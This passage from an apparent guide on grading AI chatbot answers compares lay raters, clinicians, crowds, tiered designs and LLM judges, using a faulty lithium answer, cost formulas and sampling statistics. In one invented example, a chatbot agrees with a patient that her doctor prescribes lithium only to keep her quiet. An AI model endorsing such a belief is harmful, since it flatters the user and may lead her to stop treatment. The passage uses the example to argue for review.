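| Accuracy | 0.17 | 0.67 |
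| Content, such as vague or overly technical advice | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| Language, such as wording, grammar and tone | 0.13 | 1.48 |

As expected, the clinicians found about four times as many inaccuracies as the lay people. The lay people found nearly as many content problems as the clinicians, including medical jargon and advice too general to be useful. But the clinicians found over ten times as many language problems, even though a simple division of labour would have assigned language to the lay people.

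Most of that difference comes from a few answers. Of the 40 language problems that clinicians marked, 25 were in five answers to requests such as drafting an email from a doctor to a patient. The category also included American spellings and terms that are out of place in a British hospital, which may not confuse anyone. Still, the clinicians noticed some wording that could hurt patients, such as advice to a cancer patient to get her "affairs in order". The lay raters were only imagining that they had cancer and hadn't seen how patients react to bad news, as the clinicians had.

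A weakness of nearly all this research is that the lay participants aren't the people who need the answers. Those in the study by Afolabi and colleagues were about 25 years old on average, and all were university students or graduates. An answer they find easy may be hard for an older patient who left school at 16. When Sun and colleagues showed GPT-4's answers to discussion groups that included people who had had cancer, the patients complained that the answers were full of jargon and didn't explain what the results meant for them personally. People who take lithium would be the best judges of whether the lithium answer is clear and respectful, and those who have only just started would be the best judges of whether newcomers understand it.

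### Testing what readers do

When lay people rate an answer as clear, they are only giving their opinion, and they may sincerely call it clear even if they have misunderstood it. Their answers about what they would do are also only self-reports. According to *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the study by Shekar and colleagues, participants showed a high tendency to follow potentially harmful advice. But they were imagining themselves as patients and rating how likely they would be to follow an answer. Their ratings averaged 3.85 out of 5 for low-accuracy AI answers and 3.68 for doctors' answers, which isn't a significant difference.

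Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a Columbia University experiment in which nearly 800 people, from lay people to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with the help of an AI tool that explained its reasoning. The explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, the explanations improve lay people's accuracy overall only if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ (13 + 21)).

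Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation, unless they saw the advice before making their own diagnosis, which made them more likely to defer to it. This supports having a pharmacist write down what a good answer would contain before reading the chatbot's.

Tests of real use can also reveal problems that arise before the chatbot answers. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) cite research in which an AI's diagnostic accuracy fell from 94.5% on written case descriptions to 34.5% when lay people had to describe the cases to it. They attribute the fall largely to incomplete or misleading descriptions. In their own study, they randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five versions of a chatbot that assessed their symptoms. The four versions that drew out more information were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let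 users lead the conversation. Accuracy was measured against diagnoses that participants said they had received from a healthcare provider, some of which may have been wrong or misremembered.

None of these experiments measures comprehension directly, but a team can do so with a short test. It shows an answer to people similar to the patient, leaves it in front of them as it would be at home, and asks questions like these:

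1. What, if anything, would you take for your back tonight?
2. How many tablets could you take in a day?
3. What would you do about the tremor and diarrhoea, and when?

Lay readers write their replies in their own words, because a list of options might remind them of something that wasn't in the answer. Their replies show what the answer led them to believe. Clinicians, who prepare the marking key in advance, decide whether those beliefs are right.

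A test like this also catches some effort-limited errors that no reader reports. If some readers of the original lithium answer use its dose and say three tablets, while others use its wrong daily total and say two, the team knows something is wrong with the instructions. The team should tell the readers about the errors afterwards, especially if any of them take lithium.

The team can also test how well clinicians judge what patients will understand. It asks several clinicians to predict what share of readers will answer each question correctly, before it collects the readers' replies. If the clinicians predict 90% and only 55% do, their clarity scores can't replace the test. If their predictions are usually close, the team can save money by testing readers only occasionally.

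### Splitting the hard dimensions

Completeness, urgency and empathy are hard to assign to either lay raters or clinicians because each combines two dimensions, one that depends on medical or psychological knowledge and one that depends on the reader.

Lay people can judge only part of an answer's completeness. A patient knows whether the chatbot answered everything she asked, but not whether it left out a warning she had never heard of. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues put critical omissions, such as a missing warning about a dangerous side effect, under safety, and general comprehensiveness under usefulness. A team can have clinicians rate critical omissions and lay people rate comprehensiveness. If it asks both groups for a single completeness score, lay people may rightly reward the lithium answer for dealing with the back pain while the pharmacist rightly marks it down for the missing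 warning.

Clinicians' idea of completeness can also conflict with clarity. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand (a correlation of −0.38). This may be due to chance, because the researchers calculated 45 such correlations. But readers could miss an important warning among a dozen lesser ones. Clinicians should therefore say which warnings an answer must contain, and the comprehension test should check whether readers noticed them.

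To rate urgency, the team needs to know how soon the patient should get help and how soon the answer led her to think she should. Clinicians have to settle the first question, and more than one should do so independently because they often disagree. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report that two physicians' ratings commonly differ by 30–40% or more. Lay readers should answer the second question. A clinician might take "seek prompt medical review" to mean today, while a patient takes it to mean the next free appointment, in three weeks. Clinicians would pass an answer with that wording, and the team would learn of the delay only from the lay readers' replies.

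Empathy needs the most care. Suppose another patient, who is well on lithium, writes that her doctor never listens and probably prescribes it just to keep her quiet. The chatbot replies, "It must be exhausting to feel unheard. It does sound as if he only wants to keep you quiet." The first sentence comforts her, but the second supports her guess about her doctor's motives and so gives her a reason to distrust her treatment. She may give the reply the highest score for warmth and stop taking lithium that evening, although the NHS advises patients never to stop it suddenly.

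The patient is still the best judge of whether she felt respected. But a rater with clinical training should check separately whether the chatbot agreed with a belief that could lead her to harm herself, and whether her message gave it any grounds to agree. If she had written that her doctor had ignored three requests for a blood test, the chatbot could fairly have agreed that she deserved better. Trained raters disagree about whether an answer endorses a belief, so at least two should rate each answer and discuss any differences.

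### Why one average score misleads

Averaging the two groups' scores into one number can hide the difference between an unsafe answer and an unclear one. Suppose clinicians give the original lithium answer 1 out of 5 for safety, and lay people give it 5 for clarity. A second answer contains every necessary warning, but in language only a pharmacist could follow, so it gets 5 for safety and 1 for clarity. Both average 3, even though the first could send a patient to hospital and the second needs a rewrite.

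Averaging also makes sense only if clarity is always good. In the Columbia experiment, a fluent explanation helped lay people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. If a developer rewrites the faulty lithium answer in simpler words, its clarity score may rise from 4 to 5 and its average from 2.5 to 3. But the answer will be more dangerous, because more patients will understand its advice to take ibuprofen.

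Even averaging the lay scores alone can hide differences between chatbots. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, ChatGPT scored well above Gemini for clear steps and well below it for ease of understanding. Averaging the three lay dimensions makes the chatbots look nearly the same, with scores of 4.06 for ChatGPT, 3.94 for Claude and 3.89 for Gemini.

A better rule is to use the clinical dimensions as a pass/fail test. An answer that contains a dangerous inaccuracy or leaves out a necessary warning fails, however much readers like it. The team then compares lay ratings only among the answers that pass.

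To describe a chatbot as a whole, the team should report the share of answers that pass both the clinical check and the comprehension test. It can't calculate that share from the two separate pass rates. If 90% of answers pass the clinical check and 80% pass the comprehension test, the share that pass both could be from 70% to 80%. The average of the two rates, 85%, is above that range. Clinicians and lay raters therefore have to assess the same answers, or at least the same random sample of them.

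### Who should rate what in the lithium answer

In the table below, "readers" are people similar to the patient in age, education and experience of lithium. They answer the quoted questions in their own words.

| Dimension | Rater | Reason | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Pharmacist | Readers may accept a false statement that sounds right | Are the claims about the drugs and symptoms true? "Harmless" is not. |
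| Critical omissions | Pharmacist | Readers can't miss a warning they have never heard of | Does it warn that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels? It doesn't. |
| Urgency of the case | Two or more clinicians, working separately | The judgment takes training, and clinicians often differ | How soon should someone with a new tremor and diarrhoea get help? |
| Urgency as readers understand it | Readers | Clinicians already know what the symptoms may mean | "What would you do about the tremor, and when?" Many would probably wait. |
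| Comprehension | Readers, with a key written by clinicians | People can misunderstand an answer they call clear | "How many tablets could you take in a day?" The replies will probably conflict. |
| Ability to act | Readers, with the same key | Only readers know what they can manage at home | "What would you do next about your back?" Many would buy ibuprofen, which is easy to do but unsafe here. |
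| Coverage of the question | Readers | The person who asked knows what she wanted | "Did it tell you what you can take for the pain?" It did. |
| Respect | Readers, ideally people who take lithium | Only the reader knows how the answer made her feel | "Did it take your symptoms seriously?" |
| Agreement with a harmful belief | Two clinically trained raters, with LLM judges for large samples | Lay majorities miss many cases, and agreement can feel like kindness | If she had written that the tremor was only nerves, would the answer have agreed without grounds? |
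| Trust | Readers, but reported as a risk and not as a merit | Trust makes a wrong answer more harmful | "Would you follow this advice without asking anyone?" |

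## Choosing a crowd, a panel or tiers by verifiability and stakes

Paying for better graders usually reduces the number of missed errors, but at some point the improvement stops being worth the money. That point depends on verifiability and stakes, and we have to break both into parts before we can use them in a calculation.

### What makes an output easy to check

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding one, or far more. Jason Wei gives examples of both in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). Anyone can check a finished Sudoku at a glance. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and finding out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy would take years.

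Wei lists five properties of tasks that are easy to verify. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions are easy to rank. He is mainly interested in which tasks AI can learn, but for choosing graders, the cost, delay and conclusiveness of a check matter most.

Cost is the time and pay a check takes. Recomputing the daily total in the lithium answer takes almost none of either, but judging the patient's tremor takes a clinician's time. Delay is the wait for a result, which is minutes for a software test and years for the diet. Conclusiveness is how far the check settles the question. Multiplication settles whether the total is right, but two competent doctors can read the same description of a tremor and still disagree about its urgency.

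An output can be easy to verify for one kind of error and hard to verify for another. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see whether the site loads and shows her photos, but she can't see whether it stores passwords carelessly.

Wei also points out that some research in advance can make later checks easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition. A pharmacist's rubric does the same. If Wei is right that AI learns most easily what is easiest to verify, developers will remove easy-to-check errors first, and a larger share of the remaining errors would need specialists, as also happens with mechanical checkers.

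### What a missed error costs

The stakes depend on how severe the harm is, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and what the team uses the grade for.

Reversibility can matter as much as severity. Suppose a wrong date in a meeting summary costs $500 if nobody notices, but nine times out of ten a colleague fixes it at a cost of $10. The average loss is then $59 (0.1 × 500 + 0.9 × 10). Other people are less likely to notice an error that leads a patient to take ibuprofen with lithium.

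The number of people affected multiplies the loss. If a hospital puts the lithium answer on its website and 1,000 patients follow it, the team should count the harm to all of them, but it has to pay for grading the answer only once.

A team may use grades to clear individual outputs for use, to compare two models or to approve a release. When graders check individual outputs, finding an error can prevent the harm it would cause. Grading a sample to compare models helps the team make a better choice between them, which affects all the outputs that nobody will grade.

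### The cost rule

For clearing single outputs, the team should choose the design with the lowest total of grading costs and expected losses:

total = *c* + Σ *f* × (1 − *s*) × *L*

Here *c* is the cost of grading one output. For each type of error, *f* is the average number of errors per output, *s* is the share of those errors that the design catches, and *L* is the loss from missing one. The values of *s* come from the pilot. The cost *c* should include the time people spend dismissing false alarms. If a crowd wrongly flags a fifth of outputs and each false alarm takes $10 to dismiss, that adds $2 per output.

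In this invented example, each output contains an average of 0.30 effort-limited errors and 0.05 knowledge-limited errors, and every missed error counts equally. In the tiered design, a specialist reads every output after a crowd has marked it.

| Design | Cost per output | Effort-limited errors caught | Knowledge-limited errors caught | Errors missed per 1,000 outputs | Total at $100 per missed error | Total at $5,000 per missed error |
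|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | $6 | 90% | 8% | 76 | $14 | $386 |
| One specialist | $60 | 60% | 70% | 135 | $74 | $735 |
| Tiers | $66 | 95% | 75% | 28 | $69 | $204 |

For the crowd at $5,000, the calculation is 6 + (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.92) × 5,000 = $386. The tiers catch slightly more knowledge-limited errors than the specialist does alone, partly because the crowd has already caught most of the slips, so she can concentrate on the medicine.

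The crowd is cheapest overall when a missed error costs $100, and the tiers are cheapest when it costs $5,000. Per output, the tiers cost $60 more than the crowd and miss 0.0485 fewer errors, so the two designs break even when a missed error costs about $1,240 (60 ÷ 0.0485). The team should also compare every design with no grading. Here the crowd catches 0.274 errors per output, so it pays for itself once a missed error costs more than about $22.

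A single specialist is never the best choice in this example. She costs ten times as much as the crowd and misses more errors, because effort-limited errors are six times as common as knowledge-limited ones and she catches fewer of them than the crowd does.

Sending the specialist a random half of the crowd's outputs doesn't help either. The total would be halfway between the totals for the crowd and the tiers, so whichever of those is lower would still be better. Showing her only some outputs helps if the team can pick out the ones where errors are more likely or more harmful.

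### What graders earn

Prolific, a British platform where people do online studies and data work, requires pay of at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12. It also cites research that puts the practical minimum at about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 for half-hour studies, because lower pay attracts a narrower range of people.

Specialists' pay varies much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, lists advertised rates of $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI companies, advertises $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers, according to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do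 their jobs* cites Mercor listings of up to $350 for psychiatry and $50 for generalists who look for errors in AI search output.

In January, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’* (Angelo, 2026) gave Mercor's claimed average pay as $86 an hour, and Dagens PS later found $111 on the company's site. Specialists may be getting more expensive, or Mercor may be hiring for different jobs. Most people who train AI earn less. ITPro's *Global demand for this one AI role has skyrocketed 283%* cites figures from the hiring company Deel showing that 30% earn $15 to $20 an hour and only 6% earn more than $100.

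The costs in the example fit these rates. Five crowd graders who each spend six minutes at $12 an hour cost $6, and a specialist who spends half an hour at $120 an hour costs $60. An attorney at $400 an hour would cost $200 for the same half hour, which would raise the break-even loss from $1,240 to about $4,100.

### How the choice changes with the inputs

The next table changes the invented inputs, starting from a loss of $5,000 per missed error.

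| Inputs | Crowd | One specialist | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | $386 | $735 | $204 |
| The specialist costs $200 per output | $386 | $875 | $344 |
| Both kinds of error are a tenth as common | $44 | $128 | $80 |
| Effort-limited errors cost only $100 each | $239 | $147 | $130 |
| The same, and software first removes 80% of effort-limited errors | $237 | $137 | $129 |
| The same, and the crowd no longer helps the specialist catch knowledge-limited errors | $237 | $137 | $141 |

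When errors are a tenth as common, the crowd becomes the cheapest design even at $5,000 per missed error. A better model can therefore justify cheaper grading, provided people don't start using it for riskier work.

The case for a specialist is much stronger when effort-limited and knowledge-limited errors are assigned separate losses. In the lithium answer, the contradiction about food might upset the patient's stomach, while the missing warning could put her in hospital. A team that assigns the same loss to both will spend too much on proofreading.

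Using the specialist alone is cheapest only in the last row. Even there, the tiers cost just $4 more, and nobody can measure losses and catch rates that precisely. When two designs are this close, the team might as well pick whichever is easier to run.

### Choosing between two models

Specialist graders can be worth using for a decision about a whole model even when they wouldn't be for any single output. Suppose a slip costs $10 and a knowledge-limited error costs $500. Model A makes errors at the rates in the example. Model B makes fewer slips (0.20 per output) but twice as many knowledge-limited errors (0.10 per output).

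Checking each of A's outputs isn't worthwhile, because leaving them ungraded costs $28 per output in expected losses, compared with $29 for the crowd and $72 for the tiers. But B's errors cost $52 per output, so choosing B by mistake would cost an extra $24 million over a million outputs. Having a specialist grade 400 outputs from each model would cost only $48,000.

A crowd might well choose B, because it would find 27 errors per 100 outputs from A and 19 from B, most of them slips. Weighting errors by the losses they cause helps only if the crowd finds enough of the serious ones. In 400 outputs from each model, it would find about two of A's knowledge-limited errors and three of B's, and chance could easily reverse that difference. A specialist would find about 14 of A's and 28 of B's.

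But if the two models make the same mix of errors, a crowd that misses the same share from both can rank them correctly. The mix is often roughly the same when a developer compares two versions of one model after a small change.

Missed errors matter more when approving a release, because the team needs the error rate itself. If the limit for knowledge-limited errors is one per 100 outputs and the true rate is five, a crowd that catches 8% of these errors will report 0.4 per 100 and the model will pass.

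### Six kinds of output

The table applies the rule to six kinds of output. The designs are for typical cases, and unusual stakes would change them.

| Output | How to check it | Loss from a missed error | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | A recording settles who said what within minutes | Usually small and easy to correct | One lay grader, or nobody if the participants will read it |
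| Code change | Tests take minutes but settle only what they cover | Small if the team can undo the change, large if it leaks or deletes data | Tests, then an engineer who knows the project |
| Legal memo | Citations take minutes, the argument takes a lawyer, and a court may not rule for years | Large, and hard to reverse once a client has acted | Software and lay graders for citations and slips, then a lawyer in that field |
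| Mathematical proof | A proof assistant can check a formal proof conclusively, but otherwise it can take specialists days | Mostly wasted work, which grows as others build on the result | Proof assistant, then a specialist to check the statement, with no crowd |
| Medical answer | A look-up settles some drug interactions in seconds, but urgency stays debatable | Anything from inconvenience to death | Software and lay graders for slips, a pharmacist or doctor for the substance, and a second clinician for urgency |
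| Research paper | Rerunning the code may take hours, judging the contribution takes days, and the field may need years | Misdirected money and research | Specialists in the exact question, with more of them for borderline papers |

The grading design also has to fit the time available. A patient who asks a chatbot about her back pain won't wait for a pharmacist to approve the answer. Instead, the pharmacist can grade a sample of answers before the chatbot is released, and the developer can have the chatbot refer the riskiest questions to a person.

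Tests alone may be enough for a script that someone will run once and delete. METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, which is a good reason to pay an engineer to review a change that a project will keep. The medical answer would need much less checking if it only explained how to stretch a sore back.

### Two AI papers and the researchers who graded them

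The research paper is the hardest of the six to grade, because a paper can have working code and correct arithmetic and still fail to answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 in model credit, further credit for experiments and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers, and so were unusually well prepared to grade, then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

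They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, including debugging and hundreds of experiments. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on their best ideas too early. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal signals to detect changes in its data, and when those failed, it concluded that no such signal would work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". A lay reader might recognise the leap if someone pointed it out, but would struggle to find it in a dense technical paper without knowing what else the agent could have tried.

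Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review. Even a simple automated page count would have led to the same verdict as the specialists' review, but for a reason unrelated to the research.

The agents also got reviews from other AI systems, which raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. However, these reviews listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents' own reviewer mostly called the papers "weak rejects". Since neither paper was good, the study can't measure the AI reviewers' specificity, meaning whether they would have accepted a good paper.

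The human verdicts have limits too. There were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, had answered the same questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. I doubt that bias explains such low scores, because the AI reviewers found similar faults. Kirgis and colleagues saw much the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol.

A single reviewer's judgment would be less convincing for a borderline paper. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions.

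Reviews this careful are also expensive. Kirgis and colleagues say each takes days. Three eight-hour days at the physicists' rate of $170 an hour would cost $4,080, while each agent used less than $1,500 of its $3,000 credit. Grading the paper could therefore cost more than having the model write it, not counting the experiments.

### Relying on one trusted expert

Many companies can't afford a panel and may not need one. *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), part of a guide to evaluating AI products, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator", who can listen to colleagues but makes the final decision on the standard. The expert could be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents.

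A single expert applies one standard, so changes in the scores are more likely to come from the product than from a change of graders. She also learns the product's typical failures, and nobody has to spend time reconciling verdicts. When graders disagree about matters of taste, such as how cautious a chatbot should be, someone has to choose anyway. The guide adds that if a company thinks it needs five experts to judge one interaction, its product may be too broad.

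In the last row of the table of changed inputs, a single specialist is the right choice for finding errors because software has removed most of the slips, the remaining ones cost little, and the crowd adds nothing to her knowledge. Hiring a second specialist for another $60 wouldn't pay either. If the second specialist independently caught 70% of the knowledge-limited errors and 60% of the slips that the first one missed, she would prevent only about $54 of losses per output. A panel of two becomes worthwhile once a missed knowledge-limited error costs more than about $5,600.

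But a lone expert's mistakes are hard to find, because nobody else grades the same outputs. She may also get tired. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The teaching experts reported fatigue from repetitive tasks, and the team eventually combined their reviews with the developers' judgment and an LLM judge. If an expert's catch rate falls from 70% to 50% by the end of a long day and each missed knowledge-limited error costs $5,000, the expected loss rises by $50 per output, nearly as much as her fee.

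The guide makes an exception for large organisations that work across several fields or cultures, which may need several graders and should measure how well they agree. I would also make an exception for products where a single missed error can kill someone.

### Relying on cheap graders at scale

The opposite approach is to have a crowd or an LLM judge grade everything and use specialists only to check whether those grades are good enough. If the budget lets specialists read only 1% of outputs, they miss every error in the other 99%. Suppose a specialist at $60 per output reads a random 10% of 1,000 outputs, and a crowd at $6 per output reads all of them. Both cost $6,000. With the catch rates in the example, the specialist finds about 22 errors and the crowd finds 274. Even among the 50 knowledge-limited errors, the specialist finds 3.5 and the crowd finds 4.

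Checking the cheap grader needn't take many specialist hours. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which outputs people should score to measure how closely an LLM judge's scores track human scores. Other language models first score all the outputs. The method then draws 20 random sets of outputs and picks the one where the judge's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them across the whole collection. People score only that set.

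In one medical example, 25 outputs chosen this way gave as accurate an estimate as 50 chosen at random. Grading 25 fewer outputs saves about $1,042 at five minutes each and $500 an hour, a rate Unell and colleagues take from earlier work on oncologists. Across 15 sets of human scores, the method reduced the average error by 18.7%. But it beat random selection in only 54% of individual trials, so a team that uses it once may well see no benefit.

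Unell and colleagues suggest using a judge only if its measured reliability is above a threshold chosen in advance. The cost rule can help set that threshold. At $5,000 per missed error, a $6 grader that catches 90% of slips would have to catch at least 81% of knowledge-limited errors to match the tiers in the example. A crowd that catches 8% falls far short. An LLM judge might come close, but a correlation between its scores and a doctor's doesn't establish its catch rate, because a judge can rank most answers as the doctor would and still miss every drug interaction.

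Cheap graders are the right choice when missed errors do little harm, or when nearly all of them are effort-limited. They can also be right for knowledge-limited errors if a rubric or source pack raises the catch rate enough. In that case, *c* should include the cost of writing those materials divided by the number of outputs that will use them.

### Losses that are hard to price

A team that is unwilling to put a dollar figure on a patient's death, or unable to estimate what a scandal would cost, can often calculate the cost of preventing the loss instead. In the original example, the tiers cost $60 more per output than the crowd and catch 0.0335 more knowledge-limited errors. Even if slips didn't matter at all, preventing one more knowledge-limited error would cost about $1,800. A team that grades medical answers can ask whether it would pay that much to prevent one missed warning like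 the one about lithium. It may be able to answer easily without agreeing on the value of a life.

When people disagree about the loss per error, the team should run the calculation with the lowest and highest estimates. If one manager says $3,000 and another says $300,000, tiers are better than the crowd at both figures, so the managers don't need to agree. If the estimates are $500 and $5,000, they have to resolve the disagreement, because the break-even point lies between them.

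An average loss can also obscure rare, very large losses. An average of $5,000 per missed error could mean that every error costs $5,000, or that one in a thousand costs $5 million and the rest cost nothing. The rule treats these cases the same, but a small clinic might survive the $5,000 losses and not the $5 million one.

For harms that nobody should trade against grading costs, the team can set a limit on missed errors and choose the cheapest design that meets it. Suppose it will accept at most one missed knowledge-limited error per 1,000 answers. None of the designs qualifies, since the crowd misses 46, the specialist 15 and the tiers 12.5. The tiers would need three more specialists, each independently catching 70% of what the others missed, at a total of $246 per answer. Real specialists tend to miss the same errors, so even three more might not be enough. The team would then do better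 to fix the chatbot or stop it from answering questions about medicines.

The team also has to count losses that fall on other people. The company pays for the pharmacist, but a missed error can put the patient in hospital. If the company enters only its own legal costs as *L*, the rule will lead to too little grading.

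## Running a tiered design: sampling, routing and panel size

A team that has chosen tiers still has to decide which answers its specialists read. To measure how often the chatbot is wrong, specialists should read a random sample, although they will waste most of their time on answers with nothing wrong. To stop wrong answers from reaching patients, they should read the answers most likely to contain serious errors, but that sample will overstate how often the chatbot is wrong.

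### Correcting the crowd's error rate

Suppose a crowd grades 2,000 randomly chosen answers, and the crowd and specialists separately grade another 200. The specialists find errors in 38 of the 200, or 19%. The table shows two invented cases.

| | Case one | Case two |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the answer | 18 | 34 |
| Only the crowd flags it | 6 | 2 |
| Only the specialists flag it | 20 | 4 |
| Nobody flags it | 156 | 160 |
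| Crowd's error rate on the 200 | 12% | 18% |
| Crowd's error rate on the other 2,000 | 12.5% | 18.5% |

In case one, the crowd's rate on the shared answers is 7 percentage points below the specialists', so the team adds 7 points to the crowd's rate on the other 2,000 answers. In case two it adds 1 point. Both estimates come to 19.5%. This is the simplest form of prediction-powered inference, which combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap ones. It works even when the cheap grades are badly biased, because the team uses the shared answers to measure the bias and correct for it.

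The estimates are the same but differ in precision. With the specialists' 200 grades alone, the 95% margin of error is about 5.4 points. Adding the crowd's grades reduces it to 5.1 points in case one and 2.9 in case two. To match that precision without the crowd, the specialists would have to grade about 1.13 times as many answers in case one (26 more) and 3.4 times as many in case two (480 more). At the earlier rates of $6 per answer for the crowd and $60 for specialists, the crowd's grades cost $13,200, while the extra specialist grades would cost about $1,600 in case one and $29,000 in case two.

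The difference comes from the variance of the estimate:

variance = Var(*S* − *C*)/*n* + Var(*C*)/*N*

*S* is 1 if the specialists find an error in an answer and 0 if they don't, and *C* is defined the same way for the crowd. Both groups grade the same *n* = 200 answers, and the crowd grades *N* = 2,000 more.

- Specialists alone: 0.1539/200 = 0.000770
- Case one: 0.1251/200 + 0.1094/2,000 = 0.000680
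- Case two: 0.0299/200 + 0.1508/2,000 = 0.000225

Having the crowd grade more answers shrinks only the last term, which is 8% of the total in case one. The rest, which only more specialist grades can reduce, comes from the 26 shared answers on which the crowd and the specialists disagree, mostly because the crowd missed an error.

### When the crowd's grades add nothing

Cheap crowd grades help little with knowledge-limited errors because the crowd's flags barely depend on whether such an error is present. Suppose a team wants to know only how often answers lack a necessary warning. If 5% of answers lack one, and the crowd flags 8% of those and 2% of the rest, the simple correction would be less precise than ignoring the crowd. The 200 specialist grades and 2,000 crowd grades would be only about as precise as 143 specialist grades alone, because the crowd's flags would be mostly noise.

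The remedy is to give the crowd's grades less weight. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive the best weight for comparing two systems, and the same algebra applies to one error rate. With that weight, the variance is

Var(*S*)/*n* × (1 − *ρ*² × *N*/(*n* + *N*))

where *ρ* is the correlation between the crowd's verdicts and the specialists'. In case one, *ρ*² is 0.28, and weighting raises the value of the combined data from 1.13 to 1.34 times the specialist sample. In case two, *ρ*² is 0.81 and the value rises from 3.4 to 3.8 times. For the missing warnings, *ρ*² is below 0.01, so the crowd adds less than 1%.

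Statisticians solved this problem for yes-or-no verdicts decades ago. Tenenbein introduced double sampling in 1970, and *Three Phase Sampling for Misclassified Binary Data* (Erdem, 1984) builds on it. In double sampling, the grading team works out how often specialists find errors in answers the crowd flagged and in answers it passed. In case one, specialists find errors in 18 of the 24 flagged answers (75%) and 20 of the 176 passed ones (11%). Applying these rates to all 2,200 answers, of which the crowd flagged 274 and passed 1,926, gives about 424 errors, or 19.3%. In large samples this method is as precise as the weighted correction. It also shows that about half the errors are in answers the crowd passed.

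Both methods correct the crowd towards the specialists, not towards the truth, so the estimate still leaves out any errors that the specialists miss.

### How many answers specialists should grade

In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive the share of answers that should go to the expensive grader when a cheap one grades everything:

share = √( (*c*/*C*) × *M*/(*V* − *M*) )

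Here *c* and *C* are the prices of a cheap and an expensive grade, *M* is the share of answers the two graders disagree on, and *V* is the variance of the expensive grader's verdicts (0.154 in both cases). If *M* is too close to *V*, the expensive grader should grade every answer.

With the crowd at $6 and specialists at $60, 16% of answers go to specialists under the formula in case two and 74% in case one. In case two, the team gets the same precision for 53% of what specialists alone would cost. In case one, it would pay about 9% more than for specialists alone, so the crowd isn't worth hiring for this job. Even with the best weighting, a crowd that costs a tenth as much as specialists saves money only if *ρ*² is above about 0.33.

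An LLM judge may cost only a few cents per answer, so it can save money even with a much lower correlation. But someone has to set it up and check it. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran simulations to find when that effort is worthwhile. At a *ρ*² of 0.4, each human grade combined with the judge was worth about one and a half human grades alone. Below 0.2, the gain was negligible.

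Even a very cheap judge can't replace the specialists. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows that however many answers the judge grades, people have to grade at least 1 − *ρ*² times as many as they would without it. To match the precision of 400 specialist grades, a team would need at least 289 at the correlation in case one, or 75 at the correlation in case two. In *The RAT* (2026), researchers added grades from GPT-4o mini to 200 human-graded samples, but the judge passed so many failures that even large numbers of its grades couldn't replace a modest amount of human grading.

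Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades for each system or condition, and never fewer than 15. Even 30 is too few for rare errors. If 5% of answers lack a warning, a sample of 30 has a 21% chance of containing none of them. The team also has to choose the answers at random and must not use them to improve the judge's prompt, because a judge adjusted to fit those answers will look less biased than it is.

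High agreement between a judge and people doesn't remove the need for a correction. In one set of simulations, Arawjo used a judge's raw yes-or-no grades to compare systems of equal quality. The judge's agreement with people was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which most researchers would consider excellent. The tests still produced false positives about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

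When a team compares two chatbots, cheap grades reduce the need for human grading to the extent that they predict the *difference* between the chatbots' answers. Gao and colleagues show that the fraction of human grades saved is roughly the squared correlation between the differences in human grades and the differences in cheap grades. With a squared correlation of 0.4, people need to grade about 40% fewer answers. In six machine translation data sets, having both systems translate the same texts was generally more efficient. A team should likewise put the same patient questions to both chatbots.

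### Three tiers of grading

Erdem extended double sampling to three tiers, for problems like measuring farmland with satellite images, aerial photographs and field visits. For chatbots, an LLM judge could grade every answer, crowd workers some of them, and specialists a few.

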